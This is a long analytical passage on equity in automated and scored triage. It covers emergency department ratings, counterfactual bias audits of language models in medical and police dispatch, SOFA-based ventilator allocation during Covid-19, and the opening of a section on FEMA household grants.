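The measure of equity here is the group error gap. After adjusting for vital signs, other illnesses, the hospital and several other factors, Sax and colleagues found these differences:

| Patients compared | Risk of under-triage | Risk of over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 18% higher for Black patients | 5% higher |
| Women and men | 19% lower for women | 6% lower |
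| Aged 80 or over and aged 18–29 | 34% lower for the older group | 30% lower |
| Primary language other than English, and English | 5% lower for the non-English group | 4% lower |
| Taking insulin or a similar drug, and not | 30% higher for those taking it | 10% lower |

Before adjustment, nurses under-triaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by White patients, a difference of nine visits per thousand.

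In the last row of the table, under-triage is more common and over-triage less common, as would be expected if nurses set the threshold for a high rating too high for one group. For Black patients both errors are more common, so the ratings seem to be less accurate in general, and lowering the threshold would reduce under-triage but increase over-triage.

The method used to judge the ratings may also be part of the explanation. The rules infer what patients needed from the care they received, so if doctors ordered fewer tests for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, the rules would count some correct ratings as over-triage and fail to count some missed emergencies. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in 249,829 visits to seven hospitals. Black and Hispanic patients tended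 to get less urgent ratings than White patients, but doctors then evaluated them more intensively than White patients with the same main symptom. This makes it more likely that nurses were underrating them.

The under-triage rate varied threefold across the 21 Kaiser departments, much more than it varied between racial groups. Some of this variation may reflect differences in patients, but a health system that only compared racial groups within each hospital would overlook a bigger source of unequal care.

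Gaps also vary with the kind of patient. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers 74,564 behavioural health visits. Under-triage rates were similar for Hispanic, Black and White children, at 8.1% to 8.5%, but 10.4% for children whose families preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those whose families preferred English. Among Kaiser's adults, people whose first language was not English did slightly better than others. A hospital therefore can't assume that another hospital's audit has found the gaps that matter for its own patients.

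The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the index, issued a fifth version in 2023 with new guidance on bias. The Kaiser figures predate it.

### TriageGO, a machine-learning aid for nurses

TriageGO began at Johns Hopkins University. Scott Levin co-founded a company around it in 2017, and the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter later bought the company, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*.

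The software uses the patient's age, sex, main complaint, existing medical problems, vital signs and means of arrival, such as by ambulance. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explain that it predicts the probability of three outcomes:

- **Critical care**, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- **Emergency surgery** within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department
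- **Admission** to hospital

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation specific to the patient, and can accept or reject it. Dispatchers in Copenhagen got no explanation with their alerts.

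These targets reflect danger more directly than a count of tests does, but all three depend at least partly on decisions by hospital staff. If doctors admit patients from one group less readily than equally ill patients from another, the model will learn to rate the first group as lower risk. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because complaints and medical histories also differ between groups.

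Levin and colleagues studied three emergency departments in one health system that adopted the tool at different dates between 2021 and 2023, comparing the 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after. The share of patients rated 4 or 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share rated 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and they attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Patients rated 4 or 5 often go to a fast-track area, so moving people out of level 3 shortens stays.

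Nurses rated 22,769 patients level 1 or 2 before the tool was introduced and 22,721 after, although total visits grew by about 9%. The number at level 3 fell by about 4,500. An influx of people with minor complaints could explain the larger share at levels 4 and 5, but it would not by itself reduce the number at level 3. The tool therefore probably moved patients to less urgent levels. Whether that was safe depends on how many of them were seriously ill, which cannot be determined from ratings and length of stay.

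A hospital can profit from a tool that speeds up care without knowing whether it catches more emergencies. Revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two periods as the departments saw more patients. Levin and colleagues estimate that, in a crowded department, a 5% gain in efficiency would justify paying up to $66.02 a visit for such software if most of the hospital's costs are fixed, but only $4.69 if costs rise with every visit.

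The only available results by race are second-hand. *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, an article by AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that recognition of high-severity cases improved by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and 2.4 points among White patients. It attributes the findings to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which published Hinson, Levin and colleagues' study of the tool, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three of the study's seven authors worked for Beckman Coulter, and two of those three led the data analysis.

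If the figures are right, the tool improved recognition for both groups and narrowed the gap between them by 5.3 points. But the article gives no starting rates, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. An independent replication would be more useful here than another study by the vendor.

Studies of automated triage tools rarely report results by group. AI CERTs cites a review in which only 7 of 57 triage studies did. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, lists equity and patient outcomes among the main gaps in the evidence.

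Kaiser Permanente is developing a machine-learning aid for the 21 departments that Sax and colleagues audited. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes models built on more than six million visits and a plan to check each predictor for bias. Sax also leads this project, so Kaiser has a measured human baseline to compare the tool with, which few hospitals have.

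### Language models and patient labels

Early studies tested whether language models could match hospital staff. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a University of California, San Francisco study that drew on 251,000 emergency visits. A model extracted symptoms from the clinical notes to judge how urgently patients needed treatment, and the researchers compared its judgements with the nurses' severity scores. In its summary, the university said that AI is as good as a physician at deciding whom to see first.

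Agreement with nurses is a weak standard if nurses elsewhere rate a third of critically ill patients too low. A model that copied Kaiser's nurses exactly would score perfectly on such a test while repeating all their mistakes, including the extra mistakes about Black patients.

A counterfactual audit changes one personal detail in an otherwise identical case and checks whether the output changes, so it does not require a correct answer. Omar, Soffer and colleagues applied this method to emergency medicine in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. In the version published in 2025, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 variants with the same clinical facts but a different description of the patient. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

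All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and they recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

Kaiser's nurses were more likely to under-triage Black patients, whereas the language models recommended more urgent care for patients labeled Black. Nothing in the clinical facts or in medical guidelines supported the differences in the models' recommendations, and an unnecessary invasive procedure can itself do irreversible harm. The more urgent care could be defended as compensation for a real disadvantage, but the extra mental health assessments are harder to defend that way, since nobody had shown that these patients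 were missing out on them.

Housing status is less clear-cut. The Kaiser team lists it among the facts that can help show whether a patient needs more care, and a doctor might reasonably keep someone who has nowhere safe to recover. A triage tool that used housing status well would fail a test that allows no change in the rating when the word "unhoused" appears. Age and sex raise the same problem, since TriageGO uses both. An auditor must therefore decide in advance which details may affect the rating, and why.

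Models can also infer a patient's circumstances without an explicit label. AI CERTs mentions a preprint in which language models rated patients as less urgent when given cues such as missed appointments, which correlate with race and income. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) likewise concludes that the systems respond to signals that do not reliably reflect how ill someone is. Deleting the patient's race from the record would not remove such cues, and a test that changed only the stated race would miss their effect.

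### Eleven models and a police dispatcher's script

Police dispatch adds a different risk, because too high a rating can send armed officers to someone who has done nothing wrong. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on transcripts of invented 911 calls. At the time, AI that classifies police emergencies had appeared mainly in research, though some US centres already used AI to sort non-emergency calls.

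The models used the scale of the Police Priority Dispatch System, which the researchers reduced to five levels, scored 1 to 5. OMEGA (1) needs no officer, ALPHA (2) is routine follow-up, BRAVO (3) covers past crimes and possible dangers that nobody has witnessed, DELTA (4) needs officers immediately, and ECHO (5) needs specialists. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to base the rating only on the incident.

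The audit used 15 pairs of calls, five each for religious appearance, gender and race. In the religion and race pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black man, and the other gave no such description. The gender pairs compared a woman with a man. Each model rated both versions 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, with small changes to the opening and closing words, for a total of 19,800 ratings across all models.

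Six of the pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight. Changing the personal detail in these pairs moved the average rating by 0.015 of a level. In the other nine pairs, which included loitering, an abandoned bag and a past theft, the average shift was 0.207 of a level, nearly 14 times as large. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine pairs.

Guey and colleagues report a very small p-value for this difference, but it is hard to interpret because they seem to have grouped the calls after seeing the results. The pattern is still convincing, because the two groups differ in an obvious way and human dispatchers show a similar one. In a study of 515,155 police calls that Guey and colleagues cite, classifications were accurate for 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of others.

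The average shift, ignoring its direction, was 0.193 of a level for religious appearance, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. Gender had about twice the effect in Mandarin calls (0.154) as in English ones (0.079), while race had about twice the effect in English (0.109) as in Mandarin (0.055). The averages across all three categories were almost identical, at 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin, so an overall score would not have shown either difference. The translator replaced the locations and institutions with Chinese ones, so some of the difference may come from the setting rather than the language.

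The direction of the shift varied with the story:

| Call | Detail added or changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack in the subway | Muslim appearance or name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man with a backpack waits by a monument | Muslim appearance or name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Stranger follows someone home | Victim is a woman, not a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Stranger follows the caller home | Stranger is a Black man | −0.220 | −0.110 (not significant) |
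| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Man is Black | +0.116 | +0.062 (not significant) |

A shift of +0.385 is equivalent to 38.5% of the ratings rising by one level. Who is harmed differs from row to row. A higher rating for the abandoned backpack sends officers to a man sooner because of how he looks. A caller who says a Black man followed them home may wait longer for help because the models rate the call as less urgent. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to discount racial descriptions too strongly, but their data cannot confirm this.

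### How far the dispatch results can be trusted

The scores for individual models are based on very few test calls. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest average shift (0.269), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.221), and Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest (0.033). But more than half of Claude's total comes from the monument call, in which it lowered its rating by 1.667 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. Without that call, Claude's average would be about 0.11, near the middle of the ranking. An agency choosing between models should look at the results for each call, and preferably write more calls.

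The 30 repetitions of each story add less evidence than their number suggests. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so most of the variation came from ten combinations of opening and closing words, each used three times. Repeating a story shows how stable a model's response to it is, but provides little evidence about its responses to other stories.

The comparison with no description is harder to interpret. When a caller says that a Black man followed them, the transcript includes a race but is also more specific than "a man", so some of the shift in ratings might have appeared if the caller had mentioned a White man or a man in a green jacket. To separate the effect of race from the effect of added detail, an auditor would need at least one more version of each call, with a different description of similar detail. The gender pairs avoid this problem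 because both versions name a gender, though they cannot show whether the models raised the rating for women or lowered it for men.

Other studies have designs that help separate the effect of what a description says from the effect of including one at all. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese language models, states the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in every version and changes only the values. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 100 invented cases in a neutral form and with 33 different descriptors. If nearly all the descriptors moved the answer in the same direction, the likely cause would be the presence of a description rather than its content.

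All of these tests used tidy written text. In a live call, software would first have to transcribe a frightened person's speech, possibly in an accent that it handles badly, as in Copenhagen. Developers have released newer models since the dispatch audit, and nobody appears to have published their results on the same calls. The old scores are a poor guide to these newer models, since even models of the same generation differed eightfold. Guey and colleagues have put their calls and code online, so an agency can test a model before buying it.

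### Passing one audit and failing the other

A counterfactual audit shows whether a detail changed the rating, but not which rating was right. In the dispatch audit, the researchers intended the call about hostages in an office as an ECHO, the highest level, but they report that every model rated the calls about violence in progress as DELTA. If ECHO was correct, all 11 models under-triaged a hostage-taking, and the audit recorded almost no bias because the models did so whoever the suspect was.

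An audit against real outcomes can reveal that a system misses more emergencies in one group, but not whether the personal detail caused the misses. It can disagree with an audit that changes only that detail. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B have heart attacks, and the software rates a patient as urgent only if there is chest pain. If 90 patients in group A but only 70 in group B have chest pain, the software misses 10 heart attacks in group A and 30 in group B, even though changing a patient's recorded group would not change the rating.

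| | Ignores the group | Also looks for other symptoms in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks missed in group A | 10 | 10 |
| Heart attacks missed in group B | 30 | 10 |
| Does changing the group label change any ratings? | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual audit | Passes | Fails |
| Audit of missed emergencies | Fails | Passes |

The software that fails the counterfactual audit misses fewer heart attacks, though it will probably also raise more false alarms in group B. Software that looked for the other symptoms in everyone would pass both audits but raise more false alarms in both groups. TriageGO is similar to the software that ignores the group. It does not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race can never change its recommendation, and only results by group can show whether it serves Black patients as well as White ones.

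Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. Describing the person as Muslim in appearance raised the severity rating for the abandoned backpack and lowered it for the man by the monument, and in English the two effects averaged only +0.08 of a level. An outcome audit that pooled both kinds of call might find nearly equal treatment, even though the description had distorted the response to each.

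Outcome audits also need many patients. To detect a gap as large as the one between Black and White patients at Kaiser, a hospital would need roughly 15,000 visits from each group. A department with 50,000 visits a year, 15% of them by Black patients, would take two years to record that many visits by Black patients, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. A counterfactual audit needs no patients, so an agency can run it before anyone is at risk.

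Once a tool is in use, it can also affect the evidence auditors use to judge it. If the software sends a patient to the fast track, the patient may get fewer tests as a result, and under rules like those of Sax and colleagues the low rating then looks correct. Death or a later admission would still reveal some of these errors, but auditors would miss an illness that nobody diagnosed. Hospitals can avoid this by first running the software without showing staff its ratings, as Copenhagen did with half of its alerts, and comparing those ratings with what happened to patients in each group.

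## Ventilator triage scores in the Covid-19 pandemic

In spring 2020, hospitals in the worst-hit cities feared a shortage in which some patients who needed a ventilator to live would not get one. Emergency department triage is less harsh because it sets the order in which patients see a doctor, and nearly everyone is seen eventually. The rules for a shortage like the one hospitals feared are called crisis standards of care. Under the US standards, hospitals stop filling intensive care in order of arrival and give priority to the patients most likely to survive.

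*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found that 26 states had published guidelines for allocating ventilators. Fifteen recommended a points score called the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), and others used modified versions of it. Staff can calculate the score by hand, without machine learning. None of the guidelines included information on whether anyone had tested its rules.

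### From six organs to a priority band

SOFA's designers meant it for monitoring intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, not for choosing whom to treat. It gives six organ systems 0 to 4 points each, for a total of 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient.

| Organ system | What staff measure | 0 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in | Ratio of 400 or more | Below 100, with breathing support |
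| Circulation | Blood pressure and the drugs needed to maintain it | Normal without drugs | High doses of drugs |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, from 3 to 15 | 15 | Below 6 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, a waste product | Below 1.2 mg/dL | Above 12 mg/dL |
| Blood clotting | Platelets per microlitre | 150,000 or more | Below 20,000 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, another waste product, or urine output | Below 1.2 mg/dL | Above 5 mg/dL, or almost no urine |

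States then divided the total into priority bands. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compared three widely imitated versions:

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | (none) | 15 or more |

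Some states added a penalty for chronic illness or short life expectancy. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes the Massachusetts version, which converts a patient's SOFA score into 1 to 4 points. It then adds 2 points if doctors expect an underlying condition to kill the patient within five years, or 4 points if within one year. Patients with a total of 1–2 get first priority, those with 3–5 second and those with 6–8 last. A patient with a SOFA score of 5 who is expected to live four years gets 3 points, the same as an otherwise healthy patient with a SOFA score of 11, who is much more likely to die in hospital.

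A patient's priority could therefore depend on the state. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and a condition likely to cause death within a year. New York would have given this patient high priority, Pennsylvania would have given intermediate priority, and the Massachusetts point system would have put the patient in the last priority group. Eleven states also excluded some patients outright, and an exclusion for kidney failure could rule out someone able to live for years on dialysis.

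Wide priority bands leave many patients tied. In the intensive care records that Miller and colleagues studied, 83% of stays fell into New York's first band, though most of those patients were not on a ventilator. In a severe shortage, the tie-breaker would often decide who got a ventilator. New York used a lottery, Pennsylvania used age and Washington used order of arrival.

### Plans that mostly stayed on paper

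Hospitals rarely used these scores to ration ventilators. At six Boston-area hospitals, nurses scored 498 patients in April and May 2020, but the hospitals added enough beds and ventilators to treat everyone. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, report that none of the 22 Midwestern hospitals they studied activated crisis standards. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, cite one case of ventilator rationing in New York City in spring 2020, which followed the state's guideline.

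Many health systems around the world operated under crisis standards, but the term covers any substantial change in the care a hospital can provide, and it is unclear how often staff elsewhere ranked patients by score. Most evidence about what the rules would do therefore comes from applying them to the records of patients already treated.

### Did the score overstate Black patients' risk?

The measure of equity here is the group error gap. If SOFA is equally accurate for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score should die at the same rate.

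Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) tested SOFA's mortality predictions in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, using data on 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. Of these patients, 24.4% were Black. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation, this error wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority band. These misclassified patients made up about four fifths of the Black patients in the lower bands. The team describes the simulation as rudimentary in its Penn LDI summary, *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources*.

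Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Their counts for the three states' bands can be subtracted from one another to give death rates for narrower ranges of scores:

| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

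Black patients died less often at every score except 9–11, where the difference could be due to chance. Age probably explains part of the gap, because the Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average. Adjusting for age, chronic illness and diagnosis narrowed the gap, but it was still statistically significant.

To estimate how many Black patients would lose priority, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, so that those who qualified had the same odds of death as the White patients who qualified. If Pennsylvania had only enough ventilators for its first band, the original cut-off would have wrongly excluded Black patients in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of the total. The figure was 9.0% under New York's bands and 6.5% under Maryland's. In a mild shortage that excluded only Pennsylvania's last band, the figure was 2.3%.

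The 15.6% is probably too high. These 2,601 stays are all the stays of Black patients who scored 6 or 7, and 9.4% of them ended in death. Among White patients with the same scores, who would also have missed the first band, 11.1% died. Around these scores, each extra point raises the death rate by roughly 4 percentage points, so a gap of 1.7 percentage points corresponds to about half a SOFA point, not two. The two-point correction is larger because it equalises the two groups' average risk across everyone who qualifies, including the many patients with very low scores. A fairer test of a cut-off is whether patients just below it had a lower risk of death than patients from the other group just above it.

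Some audits found no racial gap because they compared priority scores rather than deaths. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* reports no significant association between race and priority score among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. This is compatible with the results of Miller and colleagues, whose Black and White patients both had a median score of 4. Two groups can have the same scores but different chances of survival, which only a comparison of deaths would reveal.

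In Boston, Riviello and colleagues found that the score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White patients, but it put 15.2% of Black patients in the last priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients. Only 12 Black patients were in that group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers looked separately at patients with and without Covid-19. Black patients were much more likely to have Covid-19 and arrived sicker. Even a perfectly accurate score gives lower priority to a group whose living conditions have made it sicker, so making the score more accurate would not remove this disadvantage.

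### The role of creatinine

Creatinine is a waste product from muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. In a critically ill patient, a sudden rise is a sign of kidney failure and of a lower chance of survival. But SOFA assigns points for the creatinine level whether or not it is new, so someone with stable, long-standing kidney disease gets the same points as someone whose kidneys have just failed. In the data that Miller and colleagues used, 20.4% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of White patients. Black patients also have higher creatinine on average than White patients with the same kidney function.

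An invented example shows how this can deprive someone of a ventilator. Two patients with pneumonia each have an 80% chance of surviving with a ventilator and no chance without one. Both get 3 points for their lungs, 1 for low blood pressure and 1 for low platelets. The first patient has normal kidneys, for a total of 5. The second has had a creatinine level of 2.2 mg/dL for years, which adds 2 points, for a total of 7. In Pennsylvania, the first patient is in the first band and the second is in the second band. If ventilators run out before the second band is reached, the second patient dies, despite having had the same chance of surviving with one. In New York, both would be in the first band.

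The error can also reduce the number of lives saved. If the second patient's ventilator goes to someone in the first band with a 70% chance of survival, the expected loss is 0.1 lives. Correcting the score would then improve both efficiency and equity.

Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out reduced the racial error, but this also removes a real warning sign in patients whose kidneys are newly failing. Scoring the change from a patient's usual level would avoid this problem, but only when the hospital has an earlier test result. Creatinine is only part of the explanation. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney points, but 9% higher odds than White patients with the same blood-clotting points.

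*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) updates the score with revised thresholds and still includes kidney function. States would need to check whether the new score's errors differ by race before using it for triage.

### Complaints about disability and age

Disability advocates objected that exclusions and penalties for chronic conditions treated disabled people's lives as less worth saving. The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took up these complaints in several states, according to Disability Scoop's *Feds Warn Health Providers About Denying Care To Those With Disabilities* (2022). The office resolved a complaint against Pennsylvania in April 2020, after the state removed criteria that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities. Tennessee revised its plan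 in June 2020, and in May 2021 Arizona received federal advice on protecting patients from age and disability discrimination. Under federal guidance from 2022, hospitals should assess how much each patient can benefit from treatment, without stereotypes about disability.

Massachusetts published its triage rules on 7 April 2020 and revised them within two weeks. The first version penalised major chronic conditions, which advocates warned would disadvantage disabled people and minorities. Under the revised version, doctors estimated life expectancy instead. In the Boston hospitals, 8% of patients received the full 4-point penalty under the first version and 16% under the second. These were different patients in different weeks, so the increase may not mean that the new rule was harsher, but it provides no evidence that the rule was more lenient.

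Many states also dropped age from their plans or gave it less weight, after the Office for Civil Rights warned against judging a patient's worth by age. Hermsen and colleagues argue that this was a mistake. In their validation hospitals, SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. For patients over 80 it predicted 14%, and 31% died. They propose adding age to the score:

SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

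By SOFA alone, an 82-year-old with a score of 5 ranks ahead of a 35-year-old with a score of 7. Including age reverses the order, with totals of 21.6 for the 82-year-old and 11.4 for the 35-year-old. Adding age also slightly reduced the overestimate of Black patients' risk, because Black patients tend to become critically ill younger.

It is unsettled whether the law allows this age penalty. Hermsen and colleagues point out that the federal age discrimination rules allow age to be used to approximate something that is impractical to measure directly, such as a patient's chance of survival. The 2020 federal guidance was not binding, and no court tested it. But the formula gives a fit 82-year-old the same penalty as a frail one, which is hard to reconcile with individual assessment.

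### The federal disability rule in 2026

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals. In 2024 HHS issued a rule that applies this ban to medical treatment decisions. According to the disability rights group DREDF (*Update on Texas v Kennedy*, 2025), the rule covers the allocation of scarce resources, such as ventilators in a pandemic.

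Seventeen states sued to overturn the rule in September 2024. HHS eventually sided with the states that remained in the case, and on 23 September 2026 a federal judge struck out the parts that require services for disabled people to be provided in the community instead of in institutions. DREDF says the order leaves the rest of the 2024 rule intact. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not list the section on medical treatment among the struck provisions. HHS has since finalised a separate change concerning gender dysphoria.

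The ban on discriminatory treatment decisions therefore still applies in December 2026, but it remains open to challenge because the judge dismissed the states' other claims in a way that lets them sue again. No court appears to have decided whether the rule allows a points penalty for short life expectancy.

### The case for saving the most lives

A rule that saves the most lives gives every patient's life equal weight, regardless of income, race or disability. It also gives people who don't yet know whether they will fall ill, or how badly, the best average chance of surviving. Abandoning it means more people die, including people from the groups the alternative is supposed to help.

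Riviello and colleagues compared ranking patients by the Massachusetts score with a lottery, using data on 244 patients who had been on ventilators and assuming that anyone who went without one would die. If 30 had to go without, an estimated 8 patients who in fact survived would have died under the score, and 23 under the lottery. If 140 had to go without, the figures were 76 and 88, a difference that could be due to chance. No racial group consistently did better under the lottery.

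People with serious chronic conditions can reply that they already know they would rank low, so the rule that gives the best average chance of survival does not give them their best chance. Their objection is stronger against the penalty for short life expectancy, because that penalty aims to save more years of life rather than more lives, and treating a patient who then survives for three years still saves a life.

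The argument also depends on how well the score predicts who will survive. One test is to pair a patient who died with one who survived and check how often the one who died had the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the hospitals where Hermsen and colleagues validated their results, SOFA was right 54% of the time and New York's bands 51%. Adding age raised the figure to 62%. The Massachusetts score reached 79% in Boston, but among a wider mix of intensive care patients. Where a score performs like New York's bands did, a lottery would save almost as many lives, so saving the most lives is little reason to prefer the score.

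### Corrected scores, reserved shares and lotteries

The least controversial alternative is a more accurate score. Ashana and colleagues tested LAPS2, a score based on laboratory results. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 68% for SOFA, but it still overestimated Black patients' risk. Raising the cut-offs for Black patients would correct the average error directly, but Hermsen and colleagues consider this legally and politically unworkable because it would rank individuals by race.

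Adjusting for neighbourhood deprivation avoids using a patient's race. The US National Academies recommended an index of social vulnerability as a tie-breaker for Covid-19 vaccines. When tied patients have equal chances of survival, such a tie-breaker does not reduce the expected number of survivors. But with bands as wide as New York's, tied patients can have very different chances, and the ventilator may go to the one less likely to live. Neighbourhood is also only a proxy for hardship. In Boston, patients from vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores than others, so an adjustment by area might have missed many of the patients the score disadvantaged.

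A reserve system sets aside part of the supply for a particular group, such as residents of deprived districts, and ranks patients separately for each part. Its effect depends on which part is allocated first, which is easy to overlook. Suppose there are 100 ventilators, 20 of them reserved, and 15 of the 100 highest-ranked patients come from deprived districts. If the hospital allocates the reserved ventilators first, they go to those 15 patients and the next 5 from the districts, so the districts get 20 in total, 5 more than without a reserve. If it allocates the 80 open ventilators first, about 12 go to patients from the districts, who then also get the 20 reserved ones, for a total of 32. If each patient who gains a ventilator has a chance of survival 10 percentage points lower than the patient who loses it, the first method leads to 0.5 additional deaths on average and the second to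 1.7.

A weighted lottery gives every patient a chance but gives some better odds. Hospitals in Pittsburgh used one in 2020 for remdesivir, a scarce Covid-19 drug. It favoured essential workers and people from deprived neighbourhoods, and reduced the odds for patients likely to die within a year. For example, if there are 10 courses for 40 patients, and the 20 patients from deprived areas get one and a half times the chance of the other 20, their chance is 30% and the others' is 20%.

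A lottery suits such a drug better than it suits ventilators. Most patients who miss out on the drug survive anyway, so choosing at random leads to few extra deaths, whereas a patient who needs a ventilator and loses the draw will almost certainly die. Random allocation also lets researchers learn how well the drug works by comparing patients who won the draw with those who lost, provided they account for the lottery's weights.

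### Taking a ventilator away

Of the 26 state guidelines, 22 discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Many ethicists consider this equivalent to withholding it in the first place, since either decision can lead to a death, but this principle is less settled than the aim of saving the most lives. Withdrawal is also irreversible in practice, because a wrong score cannot be corrected once the patient has died.

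Walsh and colleagues simulated New York's guideline on 674 patients from one hospital system during the spring 2020 surge. Over 15 days, the guideline would have denied a ventilator to about 164 patients, 94% of whom would have had one taken away. Of the patients denied a ventilator, 44.4% had survived with one, compared with about 35% of those who would have received the reallocated machines. On these figures, moving 154 ventilators would have ended about 71 lives and saved about 53. The difference in survival rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but there is no sign that the transfers would have saved lives overall.

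The guideline's main fault was how it treated slow recovery. Nearly half of the patients selected to lose a ventilator had been on one for at least a week and had a middling score, or a low one that was not improving. About 61% of these patients survived. A deadline for improvement could also widen racial gaps, since Black patients in Boston spent a median of 15 days on a ventilator, compared with 8 days for White patients. The New York simulation did not find that the guideline worsened disparities, though race was unknown for a third of its patients.

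Reassessment is still valuable because a patient's response to treatment can reveal more than a first-day score. If doctors could never reassign a ventilator, the earliest arrivals would keep theirs however poor their prospects became, and doctors might hesitate to start treating patients whose outcome was uncertain.

Walsh and colleagues therefore tested a version that divides New York's lowest-priority group by current SOFA score and takes ventilators from the sickest first. It reallocated more ventilators, taking them from about 188 patients, but only 25.3% of those patients would have survived if they had kept them. This meant about 47 avoidable deaths among patients who lost ventilators, compared with 73 under the original rule. The researchers designed and tested the change on the same patients, so it may work less well elsewhere. Colorado took a simpler precaution and allowed withdrawal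 only after 14 to 21 days, which protects patients who recover slowly but leaves fewer ventilators for new arrivals.

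## FEMA grants to households after disasters

An agency that wrongly refuses money to a flooded family can still pay them later, whereas a death for lack of a ventilator is irreversible. In the United States, that agency is usually the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which makes grants directly to households only through its Individuals and Households Program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Individuals and Households Program (IHP)* (2025), the grants cover basic needs that insurance and other sources do not meet, such as making a home habitable again. They are not meant to restore a home to its earlier condition.

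The programme applies a series of eligibility rules and pays for verified losses up to a cap. Unlike ambulance software, it does not maximise anything. The measures of equity here are the gaps between groups in approvals and awards, and wrongful refusals (exclusion errors).

### From registration to appeal

No household can get a grant until the president approves aid to individuals for that disaster. The state's governor asks for it, FEMA makes a recommendation and the president decides. Each household then goes through these steps:

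| Step | What FEMA wants to know | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who is applying and what they lost | Partly; about 70% apply through the website |
| Identity | Whether the applicant is who they claim to be | Yes, with documents as a fallback |
| Occupancy and ownership | Whether this is the main home and, for repair money, who owns it | Partly; a records search, an inspector or documents |
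| Insurance | Whether a policy covers the loss | Unclear; the applicant must file a claim and send the result |
| Damage | Whether the disaster caused it and the home is unsafe | No, if an inspector visits |
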